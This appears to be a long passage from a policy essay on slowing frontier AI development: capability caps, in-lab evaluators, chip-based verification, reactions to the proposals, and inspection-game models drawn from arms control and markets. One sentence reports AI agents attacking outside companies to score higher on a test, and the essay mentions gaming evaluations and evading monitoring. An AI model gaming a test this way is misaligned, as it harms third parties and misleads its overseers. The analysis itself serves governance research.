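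| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable by Anthropic's index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on that index.

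Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Under a cap, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was. For example, it could leave code resembling the test out of pretraining and teach the model to program during reinforcement learning instead.

He also warns that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His concern is reasonable because a model trained to earn rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers never intended. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies to score higher on a test.

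Companies can compare how fast their loss curves fall but not yet their levels of loss, because each tests on its own private code. A neutral evaluator could run every company's model on the same secret text, adjusting for differences in how models split up words. That would make a shared limit possible, though it would still miss reinforcement learning. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but rivals would have to agree on how to weight the measures, and none would be as easy to read as the share index that triggers a trading halt.

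### Checking what happens inside a lab

Amodei's proposed wait begins when a company finishes training a model, rather than at its release, which anyone can see. The company might use the model internally for months before customers hear of it, so someone would have to look inside the company to check when the wait began.

Amodei wants the law to require resident evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. It plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor how much research is led by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

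To check that a lab waited before using a new model for research, an evaluator could start with the lab's records. If the lab finished the model on 1 March and had to wait 60 days, the evaluator would search for research jobs that used it before 30 April. Jobs that the lab called safety testing or product work would be harder to judge. For example, the model could write thousands of worked solutions for a product in its first week, and researchers could then train its successor on them. The evaluator could tell from a log which model wrote the solutions, but might have to question staff to learn why.

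Rivals might also see little of what the evaluator found. In METR's report on Anthropic, for example, the company redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, because it might have helped competitors develop similar techniques. METR could read this evidence, but other labs had to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had commissioned the report, and Salvaggio notes METR's close ties to the industry. Rivals would have more reason to trust evaluators whom they had helped choose and who reported only whether a company had kept the rule.

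Inspectors can physically count computer chips, unlike the software inside a drone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways states could check large AI projects. Some use security features built into the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, while others rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Several methods together would be harder to evade than one, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test most of the technology.

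*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of computing operations used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods could make the limit on computing ineffective.

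Chip counts suit a limit on the amount of computing better than a wait. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Even this would depend on knowing what each chip was for. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and declares that 60,000 serve customers, 25,000 run research and 15,000 train new models. If it secretly moves a tenth of the customers' chips to research, it adds 6,000, an increase of 24 percent. An inspector who counted only chips would notice nothing. (The figures are illustrative.)

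Better algorithms make a cap on computing power less effective. Kaplan writes that they have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders also usually overestimated how much computing the models took, so a rival relying on outside estimates could easily accuse a compliant company of breaking the cap. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. A cap on research computing might therefore also slow the search for better algorithms, but any existing limit would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

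### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators could have that effect, because a large company can afford them more easily than a new one, and established companies might help write the standards.

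The waiting period fits the accusation less well because it falls hardest on whoever has the strongest model, and a competitor further behind may catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's other terms also count against the accusation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would not shield companies from liability just because they had complied with the federal rules.

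Other critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that he did not think Anthropic's call for coordination was genuine, and said Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The later delays are some evidence against this, but they were small. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced them, so investors do not seem to have expected a large loss. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a chilly reception in Washington outside Anthropic.

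### China

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports stricter controls on chip exports to preserve it. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China will likely be necessary.

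A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much they rely on American work. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and delays its own progress by four. Its lead falls to four months if Chinese labs don't rely on American work at all, but only to six if the delay also holds them back by two months. The lead shrinks in both cases, but a government that assumes Chinese labs are completely independent will overestimate how much of its lead it would lose by slowing down.

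China does not appear to have responded publicly to any of the three proposals by early December. It has agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither step limits research. Amodei welcomed the channel. Xi said in Shenzhen, before both November 30 essays, that AI should remain under human control, but he did not mention AI that builds other AI. An American offer would also have to overcome a conflict, since Washington would be asking Beijing to open its data centres to inspection while trying to stop it from filling them with advanced chips.

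## How the cases compare: detection, breakout and the gain from cheating

A government tempted to break an agreement in secret must weigh what it would gain against the chance that its rival finds out in time. A simple model of that choice applies to missiles, drones and AI laboratories, and gives a rough idea of how quickly cheating must be detected.

### When cheating pays

Suppose keeping an agreement is worth C to a government. If it cheats and reaches breakout undetected, it wins W. If its rival catches it first, it loses L. Let *q* be the probability of detection before breakout. Cheating has the higher expected value if (1 − *q*)W − *q*L exceeds C, so the rival deters cheating when *q* is at least (W − C)/(W + L).

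With W = 100, L = 50 and C = 60, the threshold is 40 divided by 150, or about 0.27. A rival with little more than a one-in-four chance of catching a violation can therefore still deter it. (These figures, and those in the later examples that build on them, are illustrative.)

The chance of detecting a cheater before breakout, *q*, depends on how long breakout takes. If the rival's daily chance of discovering a continuing violation is constant, discovery takes T days on average, and breakout takes B days, then *q* = 1 − e^(−B/T). With T = 90, *q* reaches 0.27 when breakout takes about 28 days. If breakout takes only a week, *q* is about 0.07.

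The chance of detection stays the same from day to day only if inspections are unpredictable. If inspectors came on a known date every 90 days, a cheater could start the day after a visit and finish a 28-day breakout two months before the next visit.

If C exceeds W, the rivals don't need to be able to detect cheating. As in the stag hunt, a government that gets 110 from keeping the rule and 100 from breaking it will keep it, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. Human control of the final nuclear launch order may be such a case.

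Mathematicians call models like this inspection games. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe the aim as finding an inspection scheme that leads a state to comply even if it would plan any violation strategically.

Gan applies nearly the same formula to a pause in AI development. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. A country caught advancing falls back into an open race worth 1.0. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent. If the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a violation is enough to deter it. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

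Gan's figure of 12 months also falls as the pause goes on. He assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project launched later would run faster. After a year of compliance, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A monitoring system that was fast enough on the first day could be too slow by the second year, even though neither country had visibly advanced.

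### What the model leaves out

In the model, a rival never punishes an innocent party. But a malfunction can look like an attack. Experts cited by Baptista and Chen warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. A government gains less from keeping the agreement if it may be punished anyway.

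Fear that the other side will cheat has a similar effect, as in the stag hunt. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational players could be harmed by their expectations about each other.

The model also assumes that detection stops the cheater at once. The table shows how each complication changes the example, assuming that a government gets −50 if its rival punishes it by mistake and −100 if its rival breaks out first. The payoffs from cheating stay the same.

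| Complication | Detection chance needed | Breakout must take at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 percent | 28 days |
| 10 percent chance of mistaken punishment | 34 percent | 37 days |
| 10 percent chance that the rival breaks out first | 37 percent | 42 days |
| Two weeks to respond after detection | 27 percent | 42 days |
| All three | 45 percent | 67 days |

Fear of the rival can lead a side to break the agreement even when C exceeds W. If keeping the agreement is worth 110 and breaking it is worth 100, a 5 percent chance that the rival will break out first is enough to make breaking it the better choice.

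Violations that begin only in war are harder still to deter. Inspectors may have left, so *q* is low. The agreement may no longer be worth much to either side, and an enemy that is already bombing a country has few penalties left to threaten. If C and L both fall to zero, the threshold becomes W/W, or 1, so only certain detection would deter cheating. The best chance of noticing such a violation may come before the war. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that armed forces have to fit an autonomous weapon into their doctrine, training and organisation, which could leave evidence.

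Inspections also cost money and can reveal secrets. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if its price is halved. He counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the danger, stressed by Coe and Vaynman, that inspections may expose a country to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that this danger makes arms control for AI in general unlikely, but is more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI work and no economy would yet depend on the result.

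### How quickly software can break out

How long it takes to make a remotely controlled drone autonomous depends on what its owner has already prepared. Writing and testing the software may take months, but once that is done, the owner only has to install it. Kallenborn notes that autonomy may sometimes be "just a setting" on a weapon that normally has an operator, in which case there is nothing to install.

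The country that makes a weapon autonomous may not be the one that built it. FlightGlobal reported a concern that manufacturers could legally export armed drones that buyers would then make autonomous with new software.

The table applies the model to four breakouts, again with discovery taking 90 days on average. The last column shows how fast discovery would have to be to deter the cheater.

| Breakout | Time needed | Chance of detection | Average discovery time needed |
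|---|---|---|---|
| Change the software on a connected fleet | 1 minute | 0.0008 percent | 3 minutes |
| Update 500 drones by hand, with 20 crews taking ten minutes for each | About 4 hours | 0.2 percent | 13 hours |
| Put stored warheads back on missiles | 14 days | 14 percent | 45 days |
| Write and test new attack software | 180 days | 86 percent | 580 days |

For the one-minute change, *q* is about 0.000008. A heavier penalty cannot make up for a chance that small, since L would have to exceed five million when the prize is only 100. Better inspections would not help much either, since cutting the average discovery time from 90 days to one would raise *q* to only 0.0007.

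Examining records after an attack can help deter violations that do not settle the conflict. Altmann expects a treaty organisation to wait perhaps months, though probably not much longer than a year, before asking for the files on an attack. Suppose a cheater wins its 100 but investigators have an 80 percent chance of proving the violation afterwards. A later penalty of more than 50 would make cheating worth less than the 60 the state gets from complying. Such a penalty might deter a state from letting a drone choose which truck to destroy, but not from launching a decisive first strike.

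### An experiment in fast responses

Fast action can also make cheating less attractive, if the victim can respond just as fast. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reports a test of this with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs of strangers played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma on computers, changing partners after each game, for 32 games in all.

Two players who cooperated for a whole minute earned 10 points each. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned points at a rate of 14 or 18 a minute, and the other earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8 a minute. In some groups, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices almost immediately. Other groups played the minute in eight separate steps, or made one choice for the whole minute.

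The table gives the median share of time that both players cooperated, once they had some practice.

| Lone defector's payoff, then payoff if both defect | Switch at any moment | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93.1 percent | 75 percent | 0 |
| 18, 4 | 89.0 percent | 50 percent | 0 |
| 14, 8 | 90.5 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 18, 8 | 81.1 percent | 0 | 0 |
| All games | 89.3 percent | 25 percent | 0 |

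In later sessions with the 18 and 4 payoffs, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of steps. Players never settled into cooperation with two or four steps, but with sixty they cooperated nearly as much as players who could switch at any moment.

Players who could switch freely typically answered a defection in 0.62 seconds. In the game with payoffs of 18 and 4, a defector gained 8 points a minute until the other player reacted, for a total gain of less than a tenth of a point. After that, both players earned 6 points a minute less than they had by cooperating. A player facing permanent retaliation could therefore gain by defecting only in about the last 1.4 seconds. When the game had eight steps, the other player could not respond for 7.5 seconds, and a player could gain by defecting in either of the last two steps. This gave each player a reason to defect first, which could undermine cooperation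 earlier in the game.

Fast responses also made it easy to repair a breakdown. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to mutual cooperation 85 percent of the time. A player could offer to cooperate again and, if the other refused, withdraw the offer within a second and lose almost nothing.

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) found a similar median cooperation rate, 91 percent, among experienced players in 60-second games in Bologna. Ending the games at random made little difference when they lasted a minute on average. When the average was 20 seconds, median cooperation across all the games was 47 percent with a random end and 79 percent with a fixed one. The researchers attribute the gap to slower learning, because the varying lengths made it harder for players to see which strategy earned more. A military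 crisis may also be short and end unpredictably, and governments get far fewer chances to practise.

### When one move is enough

Automated responses could deter some violations the way the students' quick reactions did. Suppose two navies, A and B, agree that their uncrewed boats will stay 500 metres apart. If A's boat moves in to 450 metres to get a better photograph, B's boat can immediately move closer to another of A's vessels. A gains almost nothing and can end the contest by backing off. This works because both sides can see the distance and reverse their moves, and because a few seconds' advantage is worth very little.

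The threat of retaliation would not deter cheating if the first move brought a large prize that the victim could not take back. In the students' game with payoffs of 18 and 4, permanent retaliation from halfway through leaves a defector 3 points worse off. If defection also earned a one-off prize of 4 points, a player would do better to defect even if the other player retaliated instantly. A surprise attack that destroys most of a rival's drones on the ground brings such a prize, and a cyberattack that disables its communications might too.

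Quick responses are also risky when the evidence is unclear. The students always knew what the other player had done, but *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) models partners who have only imperfect information about each other's actions. When the partners care enough about the future, letting them change their actions more often, or giving them reports sooner, makes cooperation harder to sustain.

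Suppose a sensor gives one reading an hour and reports a violation in 10 percent of hours when the rival is honest and 30 percent when the rival is cheating. A side that retaliated after a single report would have a 92 percent chance of punishing an honest rival within a day. If it waited for a full day's readings and retaliated only after six or more reports, it would punish an honest rival on 3 percent of days and catch a cheater on 77 percent. It can wait that long only if a cheater cannot win within the day.

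### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases using the model's terms. Some of the times are estimates based on how a rule would work, because nobody has measured them.

| Case | Form of restraint | Trigger | Detection time | Breakout time | Gain from cheating | Enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detargeting pledges | Removal of peacetime targets | None | No method | Seconds to minutes | Almost none | None | Missiles stayed on alert |
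| Taking nuclear forces off alert | Minimum delay | None | Perhaps days for stored warheads; no agreed method at sea | Hours to weeks | Large in a crisis, unless the victim can retaliate | The rival, by re-alerting | Bombers came off alert in 1991, but many missiles did not |
| US–China statements on human control | Human checkpoint | A decision to use nuclear weapons; later, "major" military action | No method | Perhaps minutes | Small for launch orders, larger in battle | None | The principle survived, without rules for applying it |
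| US–China AI incident channel | Confidence-building measure | An undefined AI incident | When the other side notices the incident | Immediate, by staying silent | Secrecy | None | Agreed in September 2026, without public thresholds |
| American trading halts | Triggered halt | A fall in an index, or a share stuck at the edge of its price band | Almost immediate | Immediate | A few minutes' fees | SEC | Exchanges stopped together in March 2020 |
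| China's 2016 circuit breaker | Triggered halt | A 5 or 7 percent move in an index | Does not apply | Does not apply, since selling early was legal | None, but early sellers avoided the halt | Securities regulator | Dropped after four trading days |
| New York Stock Exchange's slow mode, 2010 | Switch to manual auctions | A fast price move | No agreement to break | No agreement to break | Rivals that stayed fast took orders | None | Orders went elsewhere |
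| IEX speed bump | Minimum delay | Every order | No agreement to break | No agreement to break | Rivals kept selling speed | SEC, which protects IEX's quotes | IEX grew, but the speed race continued |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Human control, without figures | An attack | Months, under the proposed records scheme | A minute or less, once the software exists | Speed, fewer operators and resistance to jamming | None | No treaty; talks continue until 2028 |
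| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rules of conduct | A close encounter | Seconds | Seconds | Small and brief | The other navy | An expert credits it with nearly ending unsafe manoeuvres |
| Proposed rules for autonomous craft | Safe distances and human approval to fire | A close encounter | Seconds for distance; unreliable for approval | Seconds | Small, unless the first shot is decisive | The rival | No agreement yet |
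| Proposed limits on AI cyberattacks | Human checkpoint | An attack on a protected system | Days or longer, if ever | Seconds | Potentially large in war | The rival | No agreement yet |
| Waits between AI models | Minimum delay | A much stronger model | Perhaps days with evaluators inside the company | Immediate to start, weeks to benefit | A faster successor | The company, or a US agency under Amodei's plan | One company's 14-day experiment |
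| Proposed limits on AI capability | Triggered halt | An agreed score | Depends on outside testers | Perhaps weeks of training | A stronger model | None yet | No joint limit |

The American trading halts and the Incidents at Sea Agreement have two of the best records, although a party could break either rule within seconds. Both rules governed conduct that others could see, and a party gained little by breaking either one. In the model, lowering W from 100 to 65 lowers the detection threshold from 27 percent to about 4 percent. A rule can therefore hold despite a short breakout time if cheating brings little benefit.

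Detargeting offered almost no gain from cheating either, but the pledge did little to slow a deliberate launch. China's regulator could enforce its circuit breaker perfectly, but investors could still respond to it in a harmful way without breaking any rule.

Waits between AI models are unusual because a company can violate one in a moment but needs time to benefit from the violation. If it starts using a new model for research on the first day of a 60-day wait, most of the benefit comes over the following weeks. An evaluator who notices after five days can still prevent most of it, unless the company has already used the model to make a decisive discovery.

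Unlike the exchanges, states have no common enforcer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that they generally rely on reciprocity, so a violator can expect others to develop the forbidden weapon too. With three large nuclear powers, one country's response to a violation may alarm another that complied. Partly for this reason, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers a return to the treaties of the superpower era unlikely. A conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members also failed to agree on a final document in 2026. Perry World House nevertheless thinks that AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI issues.

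### Slow steps and separate hardware

One remedy is to make the forbidden act slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verification and enforcement should make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. In the model, this raises the chance of detecting a run that would otherwise take one day from 1 percent to 67 percent. Making a one-minute software change take 100 times as long raises the chance only to 0.08 percent, so weapons need an additional physical step.

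Engineers could add one by giving each drone a separate, sealed part that releases its weapons only when it receives a code from an operator. A crew would have to replace that part to make the drone autonomous. Suppose a country has 500 drones and each replacement takes three hours. Four crews working ten hours a day would need about 38 days to convert them all. The chance of detection would then be 34 percent, which is enough to deter cheating in the example. Twenty crews could finish in less than eight days, and the chance would fall to 8 percent. Inspectors would therefore have to track the replacement parts, and perhaps the people trained to fit them. The cheater might also need only 50 of the drones, which crews could convert much faster.

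Jamming would stop such a drone from attacking, as it would under a rule requiring renewed approval. Governments would therefore be more likely to accept the sealed part on weapons they do not expect to use under heavy jamming.

Another option is to leave out the hardware that autonomy needs. Kallenborn thinks the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. This is probably right for a drone that has to recognise many kinds of target, but simpler weapons may not need such a chip. He notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home.

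A slow step helps only if the cheater cannot avoid it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a country will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared data centres but only 20 percent at hidden ones, *q* is about 20 percent, below the threshold in the example.

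*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than some problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, but this conclusion does not extend to a small program on a drone.

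### Surviving the first blow

A country can also reduce a rival's gain from cheating by making sure enough of its own forces would survive a surprise attack. If this lowers W from 100 to 50, cheating is worth less to the rival than the 60 it gets from keeping the agreement, even with no chance of detection.

Forces that can survive an attack also have less need to react quickly. A passage on nuclear strategy reproduced on the blog Isegoria describes warning time and survivability as partial substitutes. Forces that can react within fifteen minutes may deter an attack, but they leave leaders with "an awful choice" when a warning is uncertain. Leaders can wait if their missiles are hidden or mobile. Armed forces could similarly spread their drones among many bases, keep some in shelters, and maintain communications that do not depend on one network.

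Deep cuts in weapons make this harder, as they do for de-alerting. Schelling's later book, *The strategy of conflict*, considers how many missiles a country would need to have left after an attack to deter it. Suppose that number is ten, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If a treaty allows 20 missiles on each side and the attacker fires all 20, ten of the victim's should survive on average. If the attacker has hidden another 20 and fires those too, only five should survive. With a limit of 200, the same 20 hidden missiles would reduce the average number of survivors from 100 to 95.

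### Deciding what follows detection

Detection deters no one unless consequences follow. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four consequences that a violator might fear: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. The last two differ greatly in the model. The table uses an assumed value of 20 for what a return to open rivalry would be worth to the cheater.

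| Response to a detected violation | What the cheater gets | Detection chance needed | Breakout must take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement resumes without a penalty | 60 | 100 percent | No time is long enough |
| Open rivalry returns | 20 | 50 percent | 62 days |
| The rival imposes a penalty | −50 | 27 percent | 28 days |
| The rival imposes a heavier penalty | −200 | 13 percent | 13 days |

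In the first row, the victim accepts an apology and continues as before. The cheater loses nothing if it fails, so it has no reason not to try. But a harsh penalty is dangerous if the violation was an accident. An agreement could therefore set a mild response for a first unexplained breach and a heavier one for a repeated breach or a refusal to admit inspectors.

The victim must also be willing to carry out its threat. In Gan's model, the response to a secret advance is to resume AI development, which brings back the danger that the pause was meant to avoid. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in his main scenario, the leading country would rather let its rival go ahead than race. Its threat is then not credible, and even perfect monitoring can't deter the rival. Six months of safety research during the pause would make a race safe enough for the threat to be credible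 again. By month 10.4, however, growth in computing power would have left too little time for a response whose burden both countries would accept.
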